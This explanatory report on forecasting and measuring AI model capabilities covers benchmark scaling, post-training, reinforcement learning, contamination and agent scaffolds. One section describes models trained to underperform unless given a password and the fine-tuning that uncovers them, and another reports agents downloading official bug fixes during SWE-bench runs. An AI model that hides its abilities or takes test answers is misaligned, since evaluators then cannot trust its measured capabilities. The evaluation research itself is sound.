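### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Developers replace benchmarks so quickly that an old model and a new one may have no test in common. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a formula like the one above to put them on one scale, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions:

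score of model m on benchmark b = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b))).

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is the slope, which depends on how much the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. Epoch AI uses the same method, with updated data and rescaled numbers, for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

Two models that took different benchmarks can be compared through a third model that took both. Suppose both benchmarks have a slope of 1. An old model scores 50% on the first benchmark, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. A third model scores 88% on the first benchmark and 27% on the second, which puts its capability 2 units above the first benchmark's difficulty and 1 unit below the second's. The second benchmark is therefore 3 units harder than the first. A new model that scores 73% on the second benchmark is 1 unit above that benchmark's difficulty,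 and so 4 units above the old model.

Ho and colleagues fitted 179 models and 38 benchmarks together, using 1,324 scores, which cover under a fifth of the possible pairs. They dropped any model tested on three or fewer because it would have connected too few benchmarks. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does stretching the scale while flattening the slopes to match. To fix the scale, they gave WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

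On this scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The formula predicts that they score 83% and 93% on WinoGrande, but 3% and 65% on a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4. The same difference in capability can therefore produce a small or large gap in scores, depending on the benchmark.

The combined number predicted at least one expensive measurement fairly well. METR's *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI agent completes at a stated success rate. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line from the combined number to the logarithm of the time horizon, and it explained 85% of the variance. The 18 single benchmarks with enough data explained a median of 62%. However, the line was tested on randomly chosen models, many of which lay between models used to fit it, and this is easier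 than predicting the strongest models from weaker ones.

The relationship is also steep, so an error of 0.1 in the capability score changes the predicted time horizon by about 45%. The ten most capable models in the study were within about 0.2 units of each other, which corresponds to a factor of two in time horizon. The score therefore tracks progress over years well but is a poor way to choose between the current leading models.

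A single number also hides differences in what models are good at. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which requires images, Gemini models tended to score higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that the two developers optimise for different things. An evaluator interested in hacking should keep a record of the gaps between predicted and actual scores, since a model with a middling index can still be unusually good at code. Some of the gaps may instead come from differences in how the models were tested, because many scores came from outside sources that used different scaffolds for different models.

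### Rating what each question demands

Item response theory can't predict success on a question that nobody has tried. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues avoid this problem by rating the question itself in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025; peer-reviewed version in *Nature*, 2026). They wrote 18 scoring guides, each describing levels of demand from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two rate how unusual a question is and how much material it contains.

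GPT-4o applied the guides to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of the questions, its ratings agreed well with the consensus reached by five human raters. The researchers then ran 15 language models on the questions and plotted each model's success against each kind of demand. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Unlike a factor score or an Epoch capability, this measure doesn't change when someone adds other models to the study.

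A distilled version of DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model with 14 billion parameters had ability levels of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. It solved 90.5% of the problems in GSM8K, which typically require level 2 quantitative reasoning and level 1 logical reasoning. On OlymMATH Hard, a set of Olympiad problems with demands of 4 or 5, it scored 13.3%. It scored 59.1% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that requires less reasoning than the easier OlymMATH set but much more scientific knowledge. All of these benchmarks supposedly test reasoning, so whether a researcher concluded that the model can reason would depend mostly on which one they picked.

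Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program for each model to predict its probability of success on a question from the question's 18 demand levels and a rating of how hard the answer is to guess. They measured accuracy with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success receives a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure. Random predictions score 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The average was 0.84 on new questions from tasks used in training, 0.81 on tasks left out of training, and 0.75 on benchmarks left out entirely.

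A language model fine-tuned to predict success from the text of the question also reached 0.84 on familiar tasks. It dropped to 0.79 on new tasks, and on new benchmarks it fell further than the demand-based program did. The demand-based program's predicted probabilities were close to the actual success rates, with an average error of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 points on new benchmarks. But on a new benchmark, the program would rank a failure above a success in a quarter of comparisons, so an evaluator can trust it more for an average over many questions than for one particular question.

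Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports approximately 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o on unfamiliar tasks. The closest figure in the research is GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks, which is not the share of predictions that were correct. (GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so someone who always predicted success would have been right 71% of the time.)

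The ratings can also reduce the number of questions needed to test a model. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of the scales to choose small subsets of benchmark questions, so it can pick questions before any model has answered them.

### When training methods change

All of these predictions assume that the next model resembles earlier ones in how its abilities fit together. Microsoft's Phi models, which learned largely from synthetic text, are an exception in Ruan and colleagues' data. Writing out their reasoning began to help them at a lower level of ability than it did other families, but the benefit grew more slowly. Models trained mainly on code showed a similar pattern. A curve fitted to ordinary models would underestimate these models' early gains and overestimate their later ones.

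Fine-tuning can also raise some scores and leave others unchanged. Maia Polo and colleagues found that training models to follow instructions greatly improved instruction following in every model family they plotted, while reasoning improved in some and got worse in others. If the tests used for prediction reward following the format, fine-tuning could raise a model's predicted score on a reasoning task even if its reasoning hasn't improved.

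Zhou and colleagues' method made its largest errors on reasoning models. On new benchmarks, its AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for these models and by 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. The researchers attribute this to their questions rather than to how the models were trained, because the questions cover the possible combinations of demands unevenly and too few are hard enough for the best models. This is plausible, but they would need harder questions to test it. For now, the method is least reliable for reasoning models, which evaluators most need to understand.

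Testing one small model built with the new method may help. Sloth uses that model's results to estimate the family's new starting point. The correction works only if the new method helps small and large models equally, because Sloth assumes that the slopes haven't changed. A developer could check this with a second, larger model, but an outside evaluator may have only the model that the developer is about to release.

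### Targets that almost every model fails

Scores near zero are very weak evidence of where a curve will rise. Suppose two models have Epoch capabilities of 2.0 and 2.2, and they solve 2 and 4 of the 200 tasks on a new test. An S-shaped curve through those points reaches 50% at a capability of 3.31. If the stronger model had solved 6 tasks instead of 4, the curve would reach 50% at 2.82. The two extra successes lower the forecast by almost half a unit, or nearly eleven months of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated for the best models.

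They see a related problem in their own results. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so most of the scores come from the flat part of the curve, and the method probably overestimates how hard those benchmarks are. An evaluator who relied on that estimate would expect a dangerous ability to arrive later than it does.

Zhou and colleagues had few questions at level 5 or above, although they estimated some models' abilities at more than 5. To make the curves come down, they added an artificial point at level 20, where they assumed every model fails, and gave it half the total weight. The ability estimates above 5 therefore depend on that assumption as well as on the models' answers.

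Dangerous-capability tests are expensive, so evaluators run them on few models, which makes the shortage of data worse. Even for ordinary benchmarks, Ho and colleagues found that 20 of their 38 had fewer than five models in common with METR's data, too few to compare. Ruan and colleagues' curve has four constants to fit when it uses three components, so with five models only one score would be left to check the fit. When Maia Polo and colleagues predicted AgentBench scores, they had to drop the separate starting point for each model family, because the curve would otherwise have fitted the noise. Running a dangerous-capability test on a dozen older public models would help, but only if some of them score above zero.

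### Splitting a dangerous capability into steps

When almost every model fails a whole task, an evaluator can test the steps separately. An attack on a company's network might require an agent to find a weakness, write a program that exploits it, and move from the first machine to the one with the secret. Weaker models may succeed at some of these steps, which gives the evaluator scores to fit a trend to. But the steps have to reflect how someone would realistically misuse the model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes methods for anticipating misuse as immature, particularly for systems whose abilities depend on prompts, tools and other software.

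For three steps A, B and C, the chance of completing the whole task is

P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B).

Separate tests give only P(A), P(B) and P(C), and an evaluator can't work out from these how often the agent would complete the whole task. Suppose they are 90%, 80% and 70%. If success on each step were independent of success on the others, the agent would complete the task about 50% of the time. If its failures overlapped on as many targets as possible, the figure would be 70%, and if they never overlapped, it would be 40%.

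Even that range assumes each step is as easy in the middle of an attack as on its own. A separate test usually gives the agent a correct starting point. In a real attempt, the agent starts from its own earlier work, with a long transcript and perhaps a mistaken assumption about the target. An evaluator can measure the difference by saving the agent's state after it completes step A and running step B many times from there.

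The whole task also requires the agent to decide what to do next, which tests of the separate steps don't measure. Running the full task with and without a list of the steps would measure this ability. If the agent succeeds 50% of the time with the list and 10% without it, planning is its main weakness. That result would be reassuring about the risk from an agent acting alone, but much less so about the risk from a human attacker who can write the list for it.

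Ruan and colleagues' formula adds up weighted abilities, so a great strength can make up for a weakness. This is reasonable for predicting an average over many agent tasks, but it can be badly wrong for a task that needs every step to succeed. An agent that succeeds at each of two independent steps 50% of the time completes both 25% of the time. An agent that succeeds at one step 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time has the same average, but completes both only 9% of the time. Zhou and colleagues' comparison of abilities with demands fits such tasks better, because a shortfall in one necessary ability is enough to predict failure.

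Zhou and colleagues separately rate the amount of material in a question, which is a first step towards measuring how well a model chains easy steps together. But their collection includes few tasks in which an agent has to interact with its surroundings and adapt. Ruan and colleagues' predictions of agent performance are better evidence that short tests can predict long tasks, but the agents of that time used simple scaffolds and the study didn't cover dangerous tasks.

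Tests of separate steps are most useful when a model fails one of them. If an agent can write a working exploit for only 5% of targets, it can complete an attack that requires an exploit on at most 5% of them. This limit holds as long as the evaluator tried hard to get the agent's best performance and no tool or accomplice can do that step for it. High scores on every step are a reason to run the full test, not a substitute for it.

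## What fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change

A pretrained model given an exam question may respond with another exam question, because questions in its training text often came in lists. Developers mostly use fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to make it answer instead, and either method can change its score a great deal without further pretraining.

In *supervised fine-tuning*, the developer trains the model on prompts paired with good answers. The model learns to predict each answer token by token, much as it learned to predict ordinary text. When a stronger model wrote the answers, researchers call this *distillation*.

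In *reinforcement learning*, the developer supplies problems but no worked answers. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and a program marks them, for instance by checking the final answer or running the model's code against a set of tests. Training then makes successful attempts more probable and failed ones less probable. In a common version called GRPO, attempt i gets the weight

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r),

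where r is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and the mean and standard deviation cover all attempts at the same problem. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success has a weight of 1.73 and each failure a weight of −0.58. If all eight fail, there is no difference between them to learn from. Training therefore stalls on problems that the model practically never solves, as *POPE* (2026) describes. Because reinforcement learning works on attempts the model already makes, researchers disagree about whether it can teach a model anything new.

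### Three ways for a score to rise

Suppose further post-training raises the agent's score on the hypothetical hacking test from 40% to 55%. The agent may have gained a new ability, such as exploiting a kind of weakness it never could before. It may have become more reliable at breaking into targets it could already break into occasionally. Or it may have become familiar with the test.

If training gave the model a new ability, an evaluator can conclude that the earlier model really was safer. If training only made the model more reliable, an attacker willing to run the earlier model many times could already have used it to break into those targets. If training made the model more familiar with the test, either score can be misleading. The first score was too low if the agent used to lose points by submitting the secret string in the wrong format. The second is too high as a guide to real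 targets if the developer trained the agent on targets much like the ones in the test.

### GPT-4 before and after post-training

In 2024, METR measured the combined effect of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It tested the pretrained version of GPT-4 and two released versions on 195 tasks, using the same simple scaffold to let each one run commands and Python code. The tasks included repairing a misconfigured server, solving programming puzzles and answering research questions with a web browser.

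The pretrained GPT-4 model completed 5% of the tasks, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 completed 30%. OpenAI's post-training made about as much difference as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. METR then worked extensively on the scaffold, rewriting the prompts, adding tools, and training a second model on 8,947 human ratings to pick the best of eight proposed actions at each step. The success rate rose from 30% to 38%, but each figure had a margin of 6 points, and the gain was not statistically significant.

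METR gave two reasons why these figures might be too high. First, it had chosen tasks whose difficulty would separate these particular agents, and had kept some groups of tasks only because an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo had succeeded at some of them. Second, it had spent only a day or two looking for a good prompt for the pretrained model, so that model's 5% score was probably well below its best.

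There were also reasons to think the figures were too low. The tasks didn't focus on dangerous abilities, where larger gains might remain because OpenAI had perhaps done less to improve them. METR could fine-tune the models only through OpenAI's service, without full access to the weights. It also skipped some obvious techniques, such as fine-tuning the agent on human demonstrations.

These models are from 2023, so the percentages are of historical interest. The experiment can't separate the three effects. METR kept the tasks out of its development work and believed they weren't in the pretraining data, so leaked answers are an unlikely cause of the gains. But nobody can tell from the totals how often the pretrained model lacked an ability and how often it failed to behave like an agent. METR still seems right that evaluators should fine-tune a model to follow instructions and act as an agent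 before concluding that it can't do something.

### Capability boundaries

METR followed one model through successive versions. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) covers about 7,000 models from many developers. About 5,000 of the results came from public leaderboards, mainly the Open LLM Leaderboard. The researchers got the rest by testing models themselves, including some released as late as March 2026.

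For each of six benchmarks, they estimated a *capability boundary*, the score that 98% of post-trained models with a given amount of pretraining compute do not exceed. The boundary is a sigmoid, like the accuracy curves in two-stage forecasts, but it depends on the logarithm of the base model's pretraining compute and can't fall as compute rises. An ordinary fit would run through the middle of the data. To push the curve to the top, Zhang and colleagues used a lopsided penalty called the pinball loss. For a model with score y, at a point where the curve's height is q, it is close to

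0.98 × (y − q) if y is above the curve, and 0.02 × (q − y) if y is below it.

A model 10 points above the fitted curve adds 49 times as much to the loss as one 10 points below, so about 2% of models end up above the curve.

They preferred this to taking the best score because a single result can be an outlier. One fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on BIG-Bench Hard and 48% on difficult mathematics problems. The next-best models built on the same base reached 36% and 8%. Zhang and colleagues didn't investigate the cause, but they note that when an improvement works in general, other developers usually reproduce it.

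With 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining, they estimated these boundaries:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Boundary |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | 82.8% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | A mix of difficult tasks | 70.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge of many subjects | 56.3% |
| MATH level 5 | Competition mathematics | 53.9% |
| MuSR | Multi-step reasoning | 53.5% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% |

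To see whether the boundaries move as post-training improves, the researchers divided the leaderboard models into four periods up to March 2025. They fitted each boundary to the models from one period and checked what share of the next period's models stayed under it. On MMLU-Pro, GPQA, BIG-Bench Hard and MuSR, this share was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%.

That is less exact than it sounds. The share can't exceed 100%, so even a curve drawn far too high would miss by only 2 points. The result does show that no more than about 4% of the newer models beat the old boundary. Across all six benchmarks, the average error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 points for a fixed score that ignored compute. The pinball loss, which also penalises a curve for being too high, was about a fifth lower with the S-shaped curve. Compute clearly helps predict what post-training can reach, but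 less well than Zhang and colleagues suggest when they use the phrase "nearly deterministic" for the four stable benchmarks.

In mathematics, by contrast, newer models kept beating the old boundary, and the improvement came mainly from models with the most pretraining compute. In a separate analysis by model size, the estimated boundary for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% in mathematics between the start and end of the data, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro.

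The table's 53.9% for mathematics is therefore a poor guide to recent models. By the 6ND rule, training a 13-billion-parameter model on about 13 trillion tokens takes 10²⁴ FLOP, and Zhang and colleagues put the latest boundary for models of that size at 94%. Some of the difference may come from small models that trained on even more text, but a curve that pools several years of models will lag behind a moving boundary.

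The 7,000 models also provide fewer than 7,000 independent observations, because many share a base model, and all versions of a base model have the same compute value. The leaderboard data contain 633 versions of Llama 3 8B, and only 26 base models appear at least ten times in any period. Each period after the first lasted three months, and the researchers checked the curves only over the range of compute that neighbouring periods shared. The stability they found therefore applies to new post-training on models of familiar size, and is not evidence that the curves extend to models with far more compute.

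### Why pretraining is nearly enough for some tests

Zhang and colleagues also compared the boundaries with the scores of official pretrained models. These models were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on the mathematics problems and IFEval. Post-training raised scores much less on BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA and MuSR than on the mathematics problems and IFEval.

The difference probably comes from what each test requires. A model that didn't learn a fact about contract law from trillions of tokens is unlikely to learn it from the much smaller set of examples used in fine-tuning. But a model that has only learned to continue documents is unlikely to follow an instruction to answer in exactly three paragraphs, even if it could easily write them. Mathematics requires many correct steps in a row. A model may know each step and still skip the working, make a slip or never state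 a final answer, and post-training can change all of these habits.

The format of a test matters too. Multiple-choice tests help a pretrained model because it often doesn't have to write anything, whereas other tests require it to produce a full solution.

A low score from a pretrained model is stronger evidence of missing knowledge than of missing mathematical ability. Zhang and colleagues found that pretrained scores often fell as compute increased, while the best post-trained scores almost always rose. They concluded that compute predicts a model's potential better than its pretrained score does. Averaging probably explains part of this, because the boundary of best post-trained scores summarises many models at each level of compute, while a pretrained score comes from one. Forecasts of pretrained scores, such as those from Krajewski and colleagues' law, will still underestimate the finished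 model most in mathematics and instruction following.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

*Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, argues that post-training mostly extracts and amplifies useful behaviour already in the pretrained model. Its main evidence is that reinforcement learning on a few thousand mathematics problems gets much better results than researchers once got by fine-tuning a model on up to 14 million worked examples. It would be surprising if so few problems taught the mathematics itself. The essay accepts that post-training can teach new skills, but says it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new.

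*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea by giving models many attempts per problem and measuring pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. For example, reinforcement learning might turn a model that solves each of two problems on 5% of its attempts into one that always solves the first and never solves the second. Its pass@1 would rise from 5% to 50%, but its pass@256 would fall from nearly 100% to 50%.

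Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. In one experiment they trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

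Another comparison used 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The pretrained model solved 23 of them at least once. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 19, all among those 23. A model can guess a numerical answer given enough attempts, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems. For five of the six clear cases on AIME, the pretrained model had produced at least one valid solution.

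With distillation, by contrast, a model fine-tuned on solutions from the much larger DeepSeek-R1 beat its pretrained starting point at every number of attempts. This makes sense, since the solutions came from outside the model.

Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning doesn't give models new reasoning abilities and often narrows the range of problems they can solve. The first claim is better supported than the second. When they compared six training algorithms on MATH500, an easier benchmark, all six trained models scored slightly higher than the pretrained model at 256 attempts. They used only two problems to analyze whether the pretrained model would be likely to write the trained model's solutions. They also left open whether much longer training, or training in which an agent interacts with its surroundings, would give different results.

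### Replies and later evidence

*AuXSpec* (2026) cites a 2025 report by Liu and colleagues that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the set of problems a model can solve, most of all where the starting model is weak. *AuXSpec* reports a similar result on an unusual task, turning descriptions of programs into formal specifications. After 256 attempts, the starting model had solved 85.7% of the problems and the trained model 96.3%. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model didn't, and missed one that the starting model solved. The gap shrank as the number of attempts grew, though, partly because the trained model had few problems left to solve.

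*KARL* (2026) reports a similar result for agents that search for information. The trained model's best result in two attempts beat the starting model's best in 16. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on school mathematics. When applied after supervised fine-tuning, it only made the model succeed more often on problems it could already solve. Neither paper directly contradicts Yue and colleagues, because the pretrained models in their study often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to match the trained ones.

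*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) has the clearest case of a model gaining an ability. It used a family of programming puzzles that the starting model never solved. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress, as the GRPO formula predicts. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test a program passed until the model occasionally solved a whole puzzle, and then went back to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed under 1% for about 450 steps, then climbed until the model solved nearly all the puzzles.

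On more ordinary problems, the gains look much less like new ability. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 published models with the models they started from, all of which already reasoned at length before answering. Because an answer that runs out of tokens scores zero, Yang wrote the score as

pass@1 = share of answers finished × share of finished answers that are correct.

Suppose a model finishes 60% of its answers and gets half of those right, for a score of 30%. After training, it finishes 90% and gets 55% of those right, for a score of 49.5%. Of the 19.5-point improvement, 16.5 points come from finishing more answers and only 3 from getting more of the finished answers right.

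Yang found that at tight limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change came from whether models finished their answers within the limit. On problems where the trained models did better at 4,000 tokens, they scored 68% and the starting models 44%. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models reached 80% on the same problems. An evaluator who tested only at 4,000 tokens would have credited reinforcement learning with an ability the starting models already had.

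Where the starting models had enough room to finish, training mostly improved their reliability. Yang measured new ability separately by counting the problems that the trained model solved and the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts, then subtracting the reverse cases. New ability contributed at most 2.1 points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, 3.5% still looked like new ability after more attempts and a closer reading.

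This is a preprint by a single researcher, and its strict definition of a new ability affects its results. One model, ProRL v2, had the kind of prolonged training that supposedly expands abilities. Its net gain in new problems would have been 6.7 points if Yang had also counted problems on which the starting model was never right but sometimes ran out of tokens. The starting models had also learned from stronger models by distillation, which probably left less for reinforcement learning to add.

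Coding agents show a similar pattern. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) looked at 83 runs in which an agent failed a task before training. The median run passed 86% of the tests for the new feature, and an agent that close to succeeding needs better reliability more than a new skill.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new capability. According to the survey in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026), several groups found that models learn simple skills from fine-tuning and learn to combine them through reinforcement learning. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) regards such combinations as new capabilities. If a task takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it completes the task about once in a million attempts. If training raises its accuracy to 95% per step, it succeeds 36% of the time.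 The model could already do each step, but a test with 256 attempts would almost certainly record no successes before training and some after, so the ability would look entirely new. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) considers it unclear whether reinforcement learning can also teach the individual steps.

The distinction matters less for evaluating dangerous abilities than one might expect from the dispute. An attacker who can't check the model's work depends on its success rate on a single attempt (pass@1), which reinforcement learning raises a lot. An attacker who can check the work, as in the hacking test, can already use a model that succeeds once in 200 attempts.

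### Training on the test task

Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning can also raise a score by preparing the model for a particular kind of test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call this *training on the test task* in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025). A developer who knows that customers compare models on multiple-choice exams might train a model on thousands of other multiple-choice questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard this as cheating, since the developer never uses the actual test questions. But it makes comparisons unfair when only one of the models has had this practice.

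At a given amount of pretraining compute, newer models score higher on MMLU than older ones. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave every model the same practice by fine-tuning each one on the same task data before testing it. Newer and older models then followed the same scaling law, so the newer models' apparent advantage on this test had come from practice.

After the adjustment, MMLU scores also began to rise at a much smaller scale, and reported emergent jumps largely disappeared, including some that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues say the choice of metric cannot explain. Small models may learn some of the answers before they learn how to take the exam, which could explain why Du and colleagues still found a threshold on multiple-choice exams after switching to continuous measures. This explanation also fits Zhao and colleagues' experiment with Qwen models, in which much of the jump came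 from learning the answer format.

Fine-tuning on a task may teach a model some of the ability being tested as well as the format, so an adjusted score measures what the model can do after training on the task. Adjusted scores are the right comparison for judging whether developers have become better at pretraining, but someone choosing a model to use as it is needs the unadjusted score.

### Leaked questions

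The more serious problem is *contamination*, where the test questions or close copies get into the training data. Developers usually search for matching strings of text, but *BAITBENCH* (2026) lists several ways around such a filter. Someone may have paraphrased the questions, or built a training set from the benchmark without copying any of it exactly. A developer can even overfit to a test without training on it, by checking many versions of a model against the same questions and keeping the best one.

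Someone who has the training data can search for contamination more thoroughly. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. Outside evaluators generally can't do this, so they have to look for signs of contamination in the scores.

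Zhang and colleagues tried one such test on leading models, using two sets of mathematics problems. MATH-500 was older than all the models, while AIME 2025 appeared only in February 2025, so leaked AIME questions could have helped only models released after that. They fitted

logit(AIME score) = α + β·logit(MATH-500 score) + γ·(1 for models released after AIME 2025, otherwise 0),

where logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). If γ is positive, the later models did better on AIME than their MATH-500 scores predict. Across 90 models, γ was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15). This is weak evidence against large-scale leakage and can't rule out a modest amount. Even a clear positive result would be hard to interpret, because developers were improving their training for hard mathematics during the same months.

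### Fine-tuning to bring out a hidden skill

Evaluators can use fine-tuning to investigate why a model fails a test, as well as to forecast jumps as Snell and colleagues did. A little fine-tuning should help quickly if the model misunderstands the format or refuses because of its safety training, but the same amount should help much less if the model lacks the ability.

To test how well fine-tuning brings out hidden skills, researchers need models with a skill they know is there. They have made such models by training them to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. When they then fine-tuned the models without the password, a few good demonstrations often restored the full skill, and sometimes other skills hidden in the same way. Reinforcement learning also often worked when the researchers could score answers but had no demonstrations. These results are encouraging, but the researchers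 had used fine-tuning to hide the skills, so fine-tuning may restore them unusually easily. Reinforcement learning would fail if a model never showed the skill in any attempt.

Developers who publish a model's weights face a harder version of the problem, because anyone can fine-tune the model and undo its safety training. Some have therefore tried to make the model as dangerous as possible through their own fine-tuning before deciding whether to release it. OpenAI did this for biology and hacking before it released its gpt-oss models in 2025. It found that the fine-tuned models remained below its threshold for high risk and added little to what other open models could already do.

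Such a test is much better evidence than a refusal from the ordinary model. But it covers only the training data, methods and tools the developer tried. Once the weights are public, outsiders can keep trying with better ones, and the developer can't withdraw the model if they succeed.

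## What prompts, tools and scaffolds change

Outsiders often can't fine-tune a model, but anyone who can use one can change its prompt, and usually its tools and scaffold too. The effect of these changes on a score can be very large or too small to detect.

The oldest evidence concerns changes that should not matter. In 2023, Melanie Sclar and colleagues varied only the formatting of test questions, such as spacing, capital letters and punctuation. In the most extreme case, the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model of the time, differed by 76 percentage points between formats. An evaluator who tried only one format could have judged the model very good or very bad at the task, depending on the format.

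Formatting probably affects newer models less, since they have had far more training in following instructions. But rewording a task without changing its meaning still affects how well 2026 agents perform. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) reports that when Mahmud and colleagues reworded coding agents' tasks in this way, which model coped best depended on the scaffold. An evaluator therefore can't measure a model's sensitivity to wording in one scaffold and assume the result holds in others.

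### One target in two scaffolds

*MedicalHarness* (2026) defines a scaffold as three procedures, C, U and T, which run in a loop around the model π:

cₜ = C(sₜ), aₜ ~ π(· | cₜ), (oₜ, sₜ₊₁) ~ U(sₜ, aₜ).

The state s includes the history, the files and the remaining budget. C builds the context c, which is everything the model reads at step t. The model responds with an action a. U carries out the action, collects the result o and updates the state. T determines when to stop.

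Suppose the same model attacks one of the 200 targets in the invented hacking test twice, each time in a different scaffold. The minimal scaffold resembles mini-SWE-agent, a real coding scaffold that gives the model a command line and little else. The richer one resembles Claude Code or OpenCode, which add long instructions, tools for searching and editing files, and automatic summaries of long transcripts.

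The model's first response contains two commands. The minimal scaffold expects one, so it runs the first and ignores the second, and the agent continues as if both had worked. The richer scaffold parses them as two tool calls and runs both.

Next, the agent has to correct one line of a script. With only a command line, it rewrites the whole file and corrupts it with a misplaced quotation mark, whereas an editing tool lets it change just that line. But the extra tools also make the input at each step longer. Liu and Han found that the instructions and tool definitions sent with every step came to 16,600 tokens in Claude Code and 800 in mini-SWE-agent.

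A tool can also change what a test measures. When Liu and Han gave agents web access on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official fix in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off network access.

When a model's response reaches the output limit and breaks off, Claude Code prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode doesn't. In Liu and Han's runs with Qwen3.8-27B, 34 OpenCode attempts ended with a cut-off response, and 33 of them failed.

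By now the transcript is longer than the model can read at once. mini-SWE-agent then stops, which ended 11 of 45 attempts at hard coding tasks with the same Qwen model. The other scaffolds failed most of those tasks too, so better memory might not have helped. The richer scaffold summarises the earlier steps and continues. If the summary leaves out a password that the agent found at step 12, the agent may spend the rest of its budget looking for it again.

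Finally, the agent submits the right string with a line break at the end, and a strict grader rejects it. When METR (2026) ran commercial coding agents on its own tasks, it had to rescore some correct answers that contained spaces or line breaks. A scaffold that makes the model check its answer might catch the line break, but in another run the same check might lead the agent to abandon a correct answer.

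### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting, and the score compares the model's efficiency with that of human players. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, published results for OpenAI's newest model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness.

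The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning available from one request to the next, and the software compacts the conversation when it gets long.

OpenAI had already described why this matters in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which covers its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and compacted the conversation instead of dropping messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

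OpenAI had an obvious interest in that result, so the later runs by ARC Prize are better evidence. They cover six levels of reasoning effort, which sets how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
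| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
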